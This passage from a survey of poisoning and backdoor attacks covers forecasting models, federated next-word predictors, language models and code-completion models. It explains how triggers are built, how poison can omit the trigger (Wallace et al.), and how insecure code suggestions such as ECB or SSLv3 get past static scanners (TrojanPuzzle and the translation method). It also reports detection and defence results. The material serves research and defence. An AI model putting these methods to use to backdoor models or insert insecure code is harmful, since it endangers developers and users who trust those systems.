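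A neural network generates the triggers. It first estimates which of the attacked variables behave alike by comparing their slow trends and cycles, because a trigger that works on one variable will probably work on a similar one. It then uses the values just before each poisoned point to compute the trigger that follows them. Without further constraints, the network made the triggers as large as possible, since forecasters learn large deviations more easily. Lin and colleagues therefore passed its output through a function that keeps it within the size limit, and added a penalty that makes the ups and downs of each trigger roughly cancel, so that it resembles ordinary noise.

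The network learns by alternating between the two levels of the poisoning problem. After a warm-up on clean data, a surrogate forecaster trains on the poisoned series for a while. The surrogate is then frozen, and the trigger generator adjusts its triggers to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the target pattern. Each training window contains 12 values of history and 12 to predict, and the windows overlap, so many contain only part of the poison. The generator's training excludes windows whose history doesn't contain the whole trigger, and weights the others by the fraction of the target pattern that still lies in the future. A window whose history ends with the trigger has a weight of 1, the next has 6/7, and the weights fall to 1/7 for the last window used.

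### Why success is a forecast error

Researchers judge a backdoor attack on a forecasting model by how far the triggered forecast is from the target pattern, usually with the mean absolute error. A lower error means a more successful attack. If the pattern is 10, 20, 10 and the triggered model predicts 12, 17, 10, the error is (2 + 3 + 0)/3, or about 1.7. The attack success rate used for other backdoors is less suitable because it requires a rule for whether the target behaviour has appeared. A forecast will almost never equal the target pattern exactly, and any cut-off for "close enough" would be arbitrary.

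The error against the target pattern is hard to interpret without a clean model's error for comparison, because a pattern close to the normal forecast gives a low error even if the backdoor has failed. Suppose a clean model predicts 11, 11, 11 in the same situation. Its error against the pattern is 3.7, so the attack has moved the forecast about halfway to the pattern. The error also depends on the units of the data, so errors on traffic counts cannot be compared with errors on temperatures. A second measure, the error against the true values on clean inputs, shows whether the model still forecasts normally when the trigger is absent.

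Lin and colleagues reported these averages for three forecasting models (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer) and a cone-shaped pattern:

| Data | Distance from pattern: clean model | Distance from pattern: random triggers | Distance from pattern: BackTime | Normal error: clean model | Normal error: BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PEMS03 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 | 17.27 | 18.23 |
| Traffic, PEMS04 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 24.34 | 22.60 |
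| Traffic, PEMS08 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 | 19.30 | 19.67 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 | 12.75 | 8.43 |
| Electricity transformers, ETTm1 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

On PEMS03, the triggered models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they followed real traffic. Normal forecasts became only slightly less accurate, and on the weather data they improved. Surprisingly, random triggers achieved at least three quarters of BackTime's reduction on four of the five data sets, which suggests that consistently placing a trigger before the pattern matters more than optimising the trigger's shape.

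The triggers also worked on models designed differently from the surrogate, but less effectively. On PEMS03, the distance from the pattern fell from 39.86 to 14.05 for FEDformer, which was also the surrogate, and from 28.63 to 20.83 for TimesNet. The attack still worked when Lin and colleagues halved the share of poisoned timestamps to 1.5%.

### Longer forecasts and delayed patterns

BackTime's forecasts were only 12 steps long, and its pattern always began immediately after the trigger. Two later attacks each removed one of these restrictions.

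*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. A short trigger has little influence on values hundreds of steps later, and the poisoned values are a tiny part of each long window. BadTime therefore uses a small neural network to find the variables that most affect the one under attack, and splits the trigger among them. It places each fragment at the delay where that variable best predicts the target. A rise in temperature, for example, may raise electricity demand only some hours later. BadTime also poisons a mix of training windows, some whose true future already resembles the pattern the attacker wants forecast and some whose future is very different. If all the poisoned windows were alike, the model could learn to associate the pattern with their common features instead of the trigger.

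In the standard setting, the attacker poisons 10% of the training windows, each with 28 altered values in the history and a pattern covering the first 52 of the 96 forecast steps. Xiang and colleagues tested six forecasting models on seven data sets. The average distance from the pattern was about 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 for BackTime and 0.29 for BadTime. This scale is not comparable with the table above. BadTime came closer to the pattern than BackTime in all 42 combinations of model and data set, and raised the normal forecast error by 0.7% on average. For one model and data set, BadTime's distance grew from 0.336 at 96 steps to 0.505 at 720, while a clean model's distance at 720 steps was 0.960. BadTime still had an effect with 1% of the windows poisoned.

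The comparison with BackTime is uneven because BadTime's attacker has far more power, since he runs the outside company that the victim hires to train the model. He can therefore change the loss function so that errors on the poisoned part count for more than its share of the data. When Xiang and colleagues restored the ordinary loss, the distance from the pattern in their test case rose from 0.312 to 0.561, compared with 0.781 for a clean model. An attacker who can only alter the data should expect a result closer to 0.561 than to 0.312.

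The victim can remove much of the backdoor's effect by training the delivered model further on clean data. On three data sets, training on half of the original training data removed 86% to 94% of the effect, but training on 5% removed only 18% to 52%. A victim who retrains on half the data repeats much of the work that outsourcing was meant to avoid.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to an attacker who alters only the training data. It keeps BackTime's three models, 12-step forecasts and poisoning rates of 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables. Its temporally decoupled attack, TDBA, lets the pattern begin some time after the trigger, with a different delay for each variable. In the paper's example, an attacker wants a traffic model to predict congestion on side roads first and on the main road half an hour later. The trigger generator receives the desired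 starting step as an extra input, represented by a smooth bump centred on that step, and so learns to make triggers that encode the delay. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, so the experiments cover only short delays.

Liu and colleagues built two versions of TDBA, one that adapts BackTime's generator and one that runs a forecasting model backwards, from the desired future to a trigger that would precede it. On the weather data, the average distance from the pattern was 3.68 for the first and 3.48 for the second, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. The gain was smaller on PEMS03, at 17.21 and 19.72 against 22.04, and on electricity transformer readings the first version did slightly worse than BackTime, at 2.90 against 2.74. The test also favoured TDBA because it used a random delay for each variable, whereas each BackTime generator had learned a single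 delay for all of them. When Liu and colleagues removed the position input from the first version in one test, the distance rose from 16.94 to 30.64, so the triggers seem to carry information about timing.

### Detection and denoising

People cannot easily judge whether traffic counts look natural, so researchers use anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag departures, to test how stealthy these attacks are. The usual score is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned point as more suspicious than a random clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues found scores of 0.50 to 0.65 for BackTime with two detectors, and Liu and colleagues found 0.49 to 0.53 for TDBA with one of them. Xiang and colleagues used the same two detectors on three sets of electricity transformer readings and found higher scores for BackTime, from 0.60 to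 0.80. BackTime's poison is therefore less reliably hidden than the original tests suggested, although a detector with a score of 0.6 or 0.7 would still raise many false alarms.

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) combined detection with repair. They forecast phone call volume at 100 base stations in Milan from the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier. A classifier first checks these values for tampering. If it finds any, a second network called the denoiser attempts to restore the originals, and an ordinary forecaster then makes the prediction. The alternative was adversarial training, which trains a forecaster on deliberately distorted inputs.

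On clean data, the combined system had a mean squared error of 0.0188, compared with 0.0173 for an undefended forecaster and 0.0509 for the adversarially trained one. Ilbert and colleagues describe this as keeping 92.02% of the original performance. The classifier wrongly sent 39% of the clean sequences through the denoiser, but this did little harm to the forecasts.

The benefit under attack depended on how much the attacker changed. In one series of tests, the attacker could shift each altered value by up to 30% of the data's range:

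| Tampering | Undefended | Classifier and denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value in 20% of sequences | 0.0212 | 0.0251 | 0.0513 |
| Two values in 50% of sequences | 0.0434 | 0.0377 | 0.0532 |
| All three values in every sequence | 0.1145 | 0.0760 | 0.0579 |

With light tampering, the defended system was less accurate than one with no defence. With moderate tampering, it was more accurate than both the undefended system and adversarial training. Adversarial training was the most accurate when the attacker changed everything.

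Ilbert and colleagues call the attack poisoning, but like the 2016 attack on linear forecasters, it distorts the inputs of a model that has already been trained. They suggest that the denoiser could also clean new data before it enters a training set, but they did not test whether a forecaster trained on the cleaned data would be safer. They trained their classifier on the same kind of distortion it later had to detect. BackTime's triggers are smaller by design, and a defence would also have to find and remove the target patterns that follow them.

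## Poisoned text and code for next-token predictors, 2018 to 2025

Phone keyboards suggest the next word, but the messages that would best train them are private. Federated learning keeps those messages on the phones. A server sends the current model to a random group of phones, each phone trains it on its owner's messages and sends back only the changes to the model, and the server averages those changes. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that a single participant can plant a backdoor in a next-word predictor trained this way. The attack's power came mostly from tampering with the submitted changes, and much less from poisoned text.

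The simulation used 83,293 Reddit users as the phones' owners, with about 247 posts per user. The model had 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most common words, and each training round used data from 100 randomly chosen users. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence and the word the model should complete it with. The ten target sentences included praise for the food in one neighbourhood and sentences ending with the name of a bank, a car maker or a search engine. Any user who types the opening activates the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need access to anyone's phone to trigger it.

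The attacker made the poisoned text by replacing the ends of ordinary 64-word sequences with the target sentence. Because the text before the target sentence varies, the model learns to respond to the sentence in any context. The baseline was the data-poisoning version of the attack, in which the attacker's phones trained on this text and submitted the result.

The stronger version, called model replacement, also interferes with the training. The attacker computes the loss only on the last word of the target sentence, lowers the learning rate, and enlarges the resulting change before submitting it. The server updates the shared model G by

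$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i-G_t\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the model that participant i sends back, m is the number of participants in the round, n is the total number of participants, and η sets how far the server moves. With n at about 80,000 and η at 800, the server in effect divides every change by 100. An attacker who wants the shared model to become X therefore submits G + 100(X − G). Late in training, the honest participants' changes largely cancel out, so the new shared model is close to X.

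A single tampered update raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% immediately, while a single update based on poisoned text alone failed to plant the backdoor. An attacker who took part repeatedly needed to control only 0.01% of participants, or 8 out of 80,000, to average 50% backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On ordinary posts, the model predicted the right word only about 20% of the time. With poisoned text alone, the attacker needed far more participants to reach the same backdoor accuracy. The paper's results put the number at 2.5%, or about 2,000, although its introduction gives it as 400.

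After a single attack, the honest participants' training gradually erased the backdoor. Even one of the weaker backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds, and backdoors planted late in training lasted much longer than those planted early. Backdoors built on sentences with a common opening or a rare final word faded fastest. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of the model's parameters, and each participant changed only the embeddings of words in their own posts. Honest training therefore rarely changed the parameters that a rare sentence depended on.

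Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured how much the attacker had to change the model. For one target sentence, the change had a size of 53.3. It fell to 26.7 when they replaced the word before the target with one nearly 800 times rarer, and rose to 89.5 when they replaced the target with a word about a tenth as common. This fits the counting argument for rare triggers, since a rare context has fewer clean continuations to compete with the attacker's. *BackFed* (2025), a collection of standard tests for federated learning, includes the same kind of next-word backdoor and measures success on the final word.

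### Poison that never mentions its trigger

An attacker who can only post text on the web cannot tamper with a model's updates, only with its training data. Wallace and colleagues looked for training text that would make a language model disparage a product without the text mentioning that product. Sentences that insult the product by name are the obvious poison, but a developer who notices the model's behaviour can search the training data for the name and delete them.

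They started with insults that did name the product and replaced their tokens one at a time. For each replacement, they had to estimate how training on the altered sentence would change the attacker's score A, which is low when the model readily continues the product's name with an insult. Their one-step approximation of training, from θ to θ′ with a small step size η, gives

$$A(\theta')\approx A(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta A\cdot\nabla_\theta L$$

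where L is the training loss. The poison therefore helps the attacker when learning it moves the parameters in the same direction as learning the insults would. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of A is (2, 1). A candidate sentence whose training gradient is (1, 1) gives a product of 3, so a step of 0.1 lowers A by about 0.3. A candidate with a gradient of (−1, 2) gives a product of 0, and training on it doesn't help the attacker at all.

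To improve a candidate, the attacker needs to know how A would respond to a change in one of its tokens. The token affects A only through the trained parameters, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{e_i}A(\theta')=-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial e_i\,\partial\theta}\,\nabla_{\theta'}A(\theta')$$

where eᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i. The second derivative in the middle measures how a change in the token would alter the training step, which is why Wallace and colleagues call this a second-order gradient. Unlike the exact formula for the two-level problem, it doesn't require inverting the Hessian.

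To rank the possible replacements for a token, Wallace and colleagues multiplied the embedding e′ of every token in the vocabulary by this gradient and looked for the lowest products:

$$\min_{e'}\;e'^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}A(\theta')$$

This ranking is approximate, because the new token may have a very different embedding from the old one, so they also computed A directly for the best candidates. They kept replacing tokens until the sentence contained none of the tokens in the product's name. Real training shuffles the data into batches, so they placed the poison in several random batches and averaged the gradients.

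For the language-modelling experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model already trained on Wikipedia on about 50,000 Reddit comments, plus between 5 and 150 poisoned examples. The trigger was the name of a well-known smartphone. They then had the model continue the phone's name 100 times and read the results. When the poisoned examples named the phone, it took at least 50 of them before the model began to produce negative sentences. With 150 examples that didn't name it, equal to about 0.3% of the comments, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. Because the sample was only 100 continuations, that figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction, and the experiment tested only one trigger phrase.

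The same method worked better on a classifier. Fifty poisoned examples that left out the trigger, a film title, made a sentiment classifier label 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. The rate was 100% when the 50 examples included the title. In a German-to-English translation test, the poisoned examples could contain the word for "coffee" but not the words for "iced" or "hot". With up to 150 of these examples, the model translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time.

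It isn't entirely clear why poison without the trigger works. In Wallace and colleagues' published language-modelling examples, the finished poison sentences still complain about phones and mention other technology brands, so the model may carry the complaints over to a related product. The "poison frogs" attack on images worked by placing the poison close to the target inside the network. This explains only part of the result here, because before the classifier had trained on the poison, many of the poisoned sentences were further from the test sentences about the film than ordinary training sentences were. Searching for the trigger would find none of the poisoned sentences, although other defences that Wallace and colleagues tested found some.

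### Insecure suggestions in code completion

An attacker who poisons a code-completion model can get security flaws into real programs, because programmers may accept its insecure suggestions. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned two such models by adding files to the public code used to train them. One was based on GPT-2, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, and the other was a copy of Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its code editor.

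The trigger has to be something programmers write anyway, because the attacker cannot insert a special string into a victim's program. Schuster and colleagues chose three points at which programmers make a security decision. The first was the choice of encryption mode, where they wanted the model to suggest ECB, which reveals patterns in data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. The second was the protocol version for a secure connection, where they wanted SSLv3, an obsolete version that lets attackers intercept secrets. The third was the number of times to repeat the calculation that turns a password into a key, where they wanted a number low enough for attackers to guess passwords quickly.

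To make the poison, the researchers copied ordinary files from popular projects and inserted a line of code that used the insecure option. They generally used 800 such files for each option, and the clean training data came from 2,800 projects. In some attacks they also added files that used the same software library correctly, so that the model would still complete the library's other functions well.

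They also tried to affect only one project or developer. Many projects repeat a distinctive line near the top of their files, such as a copyright notice or the import of an in-house module. In this version of the attack, the poison pairs that line with the insecure choice and includes other files that lack the line and make a secure choice. If the attack works, the model learns to give bad advice only to the target. The following figures show how often the insecure choice was the model's first suggestion before and after data poisoning:

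| Model and insecure choice | Attack on everyone | Targeted attack: target's files | Targeted attack: other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| GPT-2, too few repetitions | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0% → 39.5% | 0% → 96.7% | 0% → 11.7% |

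The untargeted attack worked very well on GPT-2, and the models' accuracy on other completions stayed about the same. The targeted attacks on GPT-2 were much less precise, with about a quarter of the other files also receiving the insecure suggestion. Each targeted figure averages only three projects. The system also first discarded completions that were impossible at that point in the program, so the insecure option had fewer competitors. ECB was always among GPT-2's top five suggestions before the attack, so the poison only had to move it to first place.

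The paper's best-known figure, an increase from 0% to 73% in one targeted project, comes from model poisoning, not data poisoning. The attacker fine-tuned the finished model directly on the malicious files, which gave much better control than data poisoning. On average, ECB became the first suggestion in 73.6% of the targeted files and only 0.3% of the others.

### Hiding the insecure code

These poisoned files contain the insecure code in full, so a static scanner, which checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it, can find them. The TrojanPuzzle attack (Aghakhani et al., 2023) leaves out the word that makes the code dangerous and teaches the model to fill it in.

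Suppose an insecure function is called open_red, and the victim's files have a header that contains the word "red". In one poisoned file, the attacker changes the header's word to "river" and the function's name to open_river. In another, the attacker uses "table" and open_table. The model learns to copy the word from the header into the function's name. Given the victim's real header, it copies "red" and suggests open_red, which appeared in none of the poisoned files.

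This works only if the trigger and the insecure code have a token in common. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, removed that restriction by teaching the model to translate the token instead of copying it. Their translation rule uses embeddings. If φ(t) is the embedding of token t, the attacker chooses a token o from the victim's header and the token b that the insecure code needs, and computes the difference between them:

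$$d=\varphi(b)-\varphi(o),\qquad M(t)=\text{the token whose embedding is closest to }\varphi(t)+d$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with o at (1, 2) and b at (4, 3). The difference d would be (3, 1), and a random token at (0, 5) would translate to the token nearest to (3, 6). The poison contains many such pairs but never pairs o with b. If the model learns the general rule, it supplies the missing pair when o appears in the victim's file. With full-length embeddings, the rule often sent almost every token to the same place, so Rubel and colleagues compressed the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to 50.

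They tested both methods by fine-tuning CodeGen, a family of code models, on 3 GB of Python code. Their copying attack was a modified version of TrojanPuzzle, so the figures below are not the 2023 paper's results. About 8,400 poisoned files, based on 40 originals, made up 2% of the training samples. They gave each model up to 120 unfinished programs that contained the trigger and collected ten completions per program.

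To measure what a scanner would detect, Rubel and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep on sets of 3,200 files. Each set had two versions, one with the insecure code in full, as in the attack by Schuster and colleagues, and one with the disguised code. The last column of the table gives the share of insecure completions from models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

| Security flaw | Method | Files flagged, code in full | Files flagged, code disguised | Insecure completions (350M / 2B / 6B) |
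|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files in any folder | Copying | 1,120 | 0 | 66% / 37% / 67% |
| Too few password-hashing rounds | Copying | 2,800 | 0 | 68% / 2% / 19% |
| Database injection | Copying | 2,320 | 80 | 6% / 1% / 1% |
| Unsafe loading of data files | Translation | 2,450 | 0 | 41% / 14% / 12% |
| ECB encryption | Translation | 2,380 | 0 | 57% / 69% / 13% |
| Unchecked security certificates | Translation | 2,730 | 0 | 17% / 15% / 22% |
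| Script injection in web pages | Translation | 2,810 | 80 | 1% / 1% / 0% |

Semgrep found none of the disguised code. The two groups of 80 files it flagged were copies of originals that already contained other insecure code. However, the disguised files call functions or use values that usually don't exist, so a tool that checked them against the library's real contents could in principle find them. Semgrep doesn't make this check, and Python doesn't require it before a program runs.

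The attacks worked much less consistently than the disguise. Three of the seven flaws had low success rates in every model, and the 6-billion-parameter model suggested ECB about as often without the trigger (12%) as with it (13%). The translation method was more reliable for the flaw that allows access to files in any folder, with success rates of 64%, 77% and 73% in the three models, compared with 6% or 7% without the trigger.

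When Rubel and colleagues put random words in the trigger, the two larger models copied them correctly in 70% to 76% of completions, so trouble learning to copy does not explain the larger models' failures. For password hashing, the attack needed the model to copy only the first half of a year from a copyright notice, which would give a dangerously low number of rounds. The larger models tended to write the whole year, which is large enough to meet the recommended minimum.

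With copying and the smallest model, 1% poison worked about as well as 2%. At 0.2%, the attack still produced insecure password hashing in 32% of completions but had no measurable effect on file access. The test files also made the attack easier, because the trigger was never more than 150 lines above the point of completion. Licence notices are normally at the top of a file, and these models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so they could miss a trigger in the notice when completing code further down a long file. Models that can read more tokens at once would remove that obstacle.

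Perplexity on clean code did not reveal the poisoning. For each model size, the poisoned and clean versions had average perplexities within 0.01 of each other. The poisoned model learns a rule for a very unusual situation, which hardly affects its average perplexity on ordinary code.

Rubel and colleagues also tried to let the attacker choose the insecure code after training. Numbers in a comment specify which words the model should pick from the lines below it and combine into a suggestion. Even with 10% poison, the attack worked well only when the model had three to five words to choose from, with success rates of 93% and 87% in the two larger models. With 10 to 15 words, the rate fell below 10%, and Rubel and colleagues concluded that the attack had no practical use on models of that size.

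TrojanPuzzle and the translation method hide the harmful output, whereas Wallace and colleagues hid the trigger and left the insults visible. Later work on pretraining leaves the target behaviour out of the data altogether.

### The length and position of the trigger

Attacks on code take their triggers from what programmers already write. Attackers who write their own triggers must also choose the length and position. Jiang and colleagues tested these choices in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia articles and company emails. Their triggers were phrases about astronomy, and the model was supposed to respond with a passage full of medical terms. Neither subject was related to the training text, which made successful attacks easy to recognise.

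They expressed the trigger's length as a share of the input and used about 6%, or 6 trigger tokens in a 100-token text. In a 2024 follow-up, Jiang and colleagues varied this share by repeating a rare word more or fewer times. When they cut the trigger to a quarter of its original length, the attack almost never worked on either kind of text. Natural sentences about astronomy worked better as triggers than repeated rare words of the same length.

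The 2023 experiments compared three positions: the start of the text, a random point within it, and several random points with the trigger split into pieces. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's parameters, with prefix-tuning, which trains only a small set of added ones. With 5% of the training samples poisoned, the following shares of the target phrases appeared in the output:

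| Text and training method | Start | One random point | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, all parameters | 3.6% | 61.0% | 42.2% |
| Wikipedia, added parameters | 97.6% | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| Emails, all parameters | 21.4% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Emails, added parameters | 79.3% | 39.8% | 92.5% |

No trigger position worked best in every case. With 1% of the data poisoned, models given ordinary fine-tuning produced almost none of the target phrases in either kind of text. The paper's abstract reports success with as little as 1%, but that result is for summarisation, where a trigger at the start of the document made the model produce nearly all of the target phrases.

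The table shows Target Match, which Jiang and colleagues define as the average share of the target phrases in an output. They computed it for inputs with the trigger, where a high score means the attack worked, and for clean inputs, where a low score means the backdoor stayed hidden.

Target Match was proposed because ROUGE, a standard score for the overlap between two texts, can be misleading for text completion. A poisoned model often completes the given sentence before starting the attacker's passage, and the extra words lower the overlap. In one test with 10% poison, the version of ROUGE that counts shared words was only 0.26 out of 1, while Target Match was 98.8%.

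Perplexity can also be misleading. The poisoned model tested by Jiang and colleagues produced almost none of the target phrases unless the trigger was present. Yet its perplexity on test texts followed by the attacker's passage was similar with the trigger (11.5) and without it (12.6), compared with 36.5 and 33.5 for a clean model. A likely explanation is that the model had memorised the passage and could predict most of it from its first few words, so the trigger mattered mainly for whether the passage began. An average over the whole text would barely reflect this.

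In the follow-up, Jiang and colleagues used prefix-tuning throughout and found that triggers worked best at the start of the text and worst at a single random point. This differs from the 2023 results, in which splitting the trigger generally worked better for text completion. Part of the reason may be that the follow-up trained more added parameters for the Wikipedia text. In a separate test on that text, quadrupling the number of these parameters raised the attack's success rate from about 20% to 80%.

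## Generative models that write poisoned sequences, 2019 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far create poisoned examples one at a time, by filling in a template or searching for better tokens. An attacker can instead train a model, called a generator, to write them. Training the generator takes time, but it can then produce thousands of examples with little extra effort.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) compared the two approaches on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each attack used poison equal to 3% of the training data to make a classifier less accurate. The back-gradient method from 2017, which optimises poisoned images one by one, ran for 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. A trained generator lowered it by 1.1 points in 75 hours, and would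 have needed no more time to produce more poison. The generator doesn't account for all of the difference in results, because Lu and colleagues also used a different optimisation method.

Poison designed only to do damage tends to look unlike clean data, so a filter that discards outliers can remove much of it. An attacker can train a generator to evade such a filter by penalising output that looks unusual.

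### pGAN

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built such a penalty into an attack called pGAN. pGAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. One, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial examples. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from genuine ones. pGAN adds a classifier that stands in for the victim's model and trains on a mixture of clean data and the generator's output.

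The generator's training maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell_C(G(z))\big]$$

where G(z) is the example produced from random numbers z, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is genuine, ℓ_C is the classifier's loss on it, and ρ is the share of poison in the classifier's training data. The weight α sets the balance between fooling the discriminator and causing errors in the classifier.

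Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the generator could produce either of two images. The convincing image has a D of 0.8 and a classifier loss of 0.5, and the crude one has a D of 0.1 and a loss of 2. With α at 0.1, the crude image scores higher, at 0.91 against 0.39. With α at 0.9, the convincing image scores higher, at 1.47 against 0.19. At α = 1, pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN that imitates clean data, and at α = 0 nothing in its objective rewards poison that looks realistic.

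The experiments attacked labelled image classifiers, and the attacker chose both the images and their labels. In one test, a classifier had to distinguish threes from fives, and all the poison was labelled "five". An outlier filter screened the training data first. With α at 0.1, the error rate rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when 40% of the training data was poison. Many of the poisoned images combined features of both digits. The filter discarded about 5% of genuine images and a smaller share of the poison.

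A narrower attack, which made a classifier for all ten digits misread threes as fives, needed much less poison. With 4% poison, the share of threes read as fives rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. In attacks meant to cause general damage, a fixed 20% share of poison had less effect on larger training sets.

pGAN's objective has a weakness that matters for sequences too. It rewards errors on the poison itself, while the attacker wants errors on clean data. Lu and colleagues criticise other attacks for the same shortcut, since a classifier may find the poison difficult and still handle clean images well.

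### What changes when the poison is a sequence

To adapt pGAN to a language model, an attacker would replace the classifier with a next-token predictor and ℓ_C with the next-token loss. But rewarding the generator for a high loss on the poison would push it towards gibberish. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an average loss of at least 10.8, however long the model trains on such tokens, and learning to predict random tokens after other random tokens need not harm the model's predictions on normal text. An attacker who wants a particular behaviour has to reward the generator using the score A from the two-level problem, which measures what the trained model does on chosen inputs.

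Training the generator also requires gradients from the discriminator and the victim's model, which show how a small change in the generator's output would affect them. This works for pixels and for the sensor readings that BackTime's trigger generator produces, because both are continuous numbers, but it fails for tokens. Suppose a text generator gives "open" a probability of 0.60 and "closed" 0.40, and writes the more likely word. If a small adjustment changes these to 0.59 and 0.41, it still writes "open", so the victim's loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. When the probabilities cross, the word changes abruptly, and the gradient doesn't exist at that point.

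### Writing sentences around a trigger

In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020), Chan, Tay and colleagues avoided this problem by editing a continuous representation of the text. An autoencoder's encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. Their version, CARA, adds GAN-style training to keep the space of vectors smooth, so that a slightly altered vector still decodes into a natural sentence.

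To insert a trigger, the attacker encodes a sentence as z, moves it in a fixed direction δ, and decodes the result:

$$z'=\frac{z+s\,\delta}{\|z+s\,\delta\|}$$

The number s sets the trigger's strength, and the division keeps every vector at length 1. In two dimensions, a trigger with direction (0, 1) and strength 0.5 moves a sentence from (1, 0) to (0.89, 0.45). The direction can represent a subject. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues found such a direction by averaging the vectors of restaurant reviews that contained a chosen word. They could also use gradients to search for a direction far from the vectors of the class they wanted the victim to predict.

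The decoded sentences were mostly natural, but they didn't always keep the original meaning. Adding a "waitress" direction turned praise for a restaurant's Chinese food into praise for its waitress. The sentence was still positive, which was enough for an attack on a sentiment classifier. Chan and colleagues then mislabelled the altered sentences, which made this a dirty-label backdoor. With 1% poisoned data, the classifier put more than 80% of triggered inputs in the attacker's chosen class. The team did not test CARA on next-token predictors.

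Another solution is to have a language model write the trigger sentence, without using gradients from the victim model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, with an attack called TrojanLM. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on two million pairs of neighbouring sentences from web pages. For each pair, the model saw one sentence and two to five words from the other, which it learned to write in full. Given a new text and the attacker's trigger words, it writes a sentence that contains those words and fits the text. The attacker inserts this sentence at a random point and pairs the altered text with the desired output.

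Because the trigger words can be common ones, TrojanLM can require two of them together, so that the model behaves normally when only one appears. Poison containing both words was not enough to produce this behaviour. One poisoned classifier, built on the XLNet language model, gave the right answer for only 20% to 36% of texts that contained just one of the words. TrojanLM therefore generates extra sentences with one trigger word each and pairs them with correct outputs, which raised the figure to 98% or 99%. Schuster and colleagues had used similar counterexamples when they tried to confine bad code suggestions to one project.

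TrojanLM's targets included toxicity detection, question answering and text completion with GPT-2, which is an unlabelled next-token task. The attacker trains the corrupted model and gives it to the victim. The sentence generator could also supply poison for an attack that only tampers with the training data, but the experiments don't show how well this would work if the victim trained the model.

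### Fake histories for next-item recommenders

Next-item recommenders provide better evidence, because researchers have tested generated poison on them in attacks that change only the training data. The attacker opens fake accounts on a shopping site, and each account's purchases or reviews form a sequence that the recommender learns to continue. The attacker usually wants to promote an item that few people buy. Every token is a real item from the catalogue, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about grammar, but a history can still look odd if it repeats an item or combines items that nobody buys together.

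In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a generator called LOKI to write poisoned sequences. Their attacker can see all users' histories but not the recommender's design or parameters, and doesn't know when the site will retrain it. They therefore trained LOKI on a simulator that combines the rankings of several recommenders.

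LOKI builds a history using reinforcement learning, which needs a reward but no gradient through the choice of items. At each step, a neural network reads the history so far and chooses a group of items, such as the target items, items the targeted users have already chosen, or a cluster of similar products. LOKI then picks an item at random from that group. Choosing among groups is much easier to learn than choosing among more than 12,000 individual products.

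The reward is an estimate of how much the new history would raise the target items' scores. Retraining the simulator for every history would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues used an influence function, which estimates the effect of adding one training example z to a data set of N examples:

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here f is the recommender's score for a target item and a targeted user, L is the training loss, and H is the Hessian. The calculation approximates the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient without writing out all of H. If training on z would move the parameters in a direction that increases f, the history receives a positive reward.

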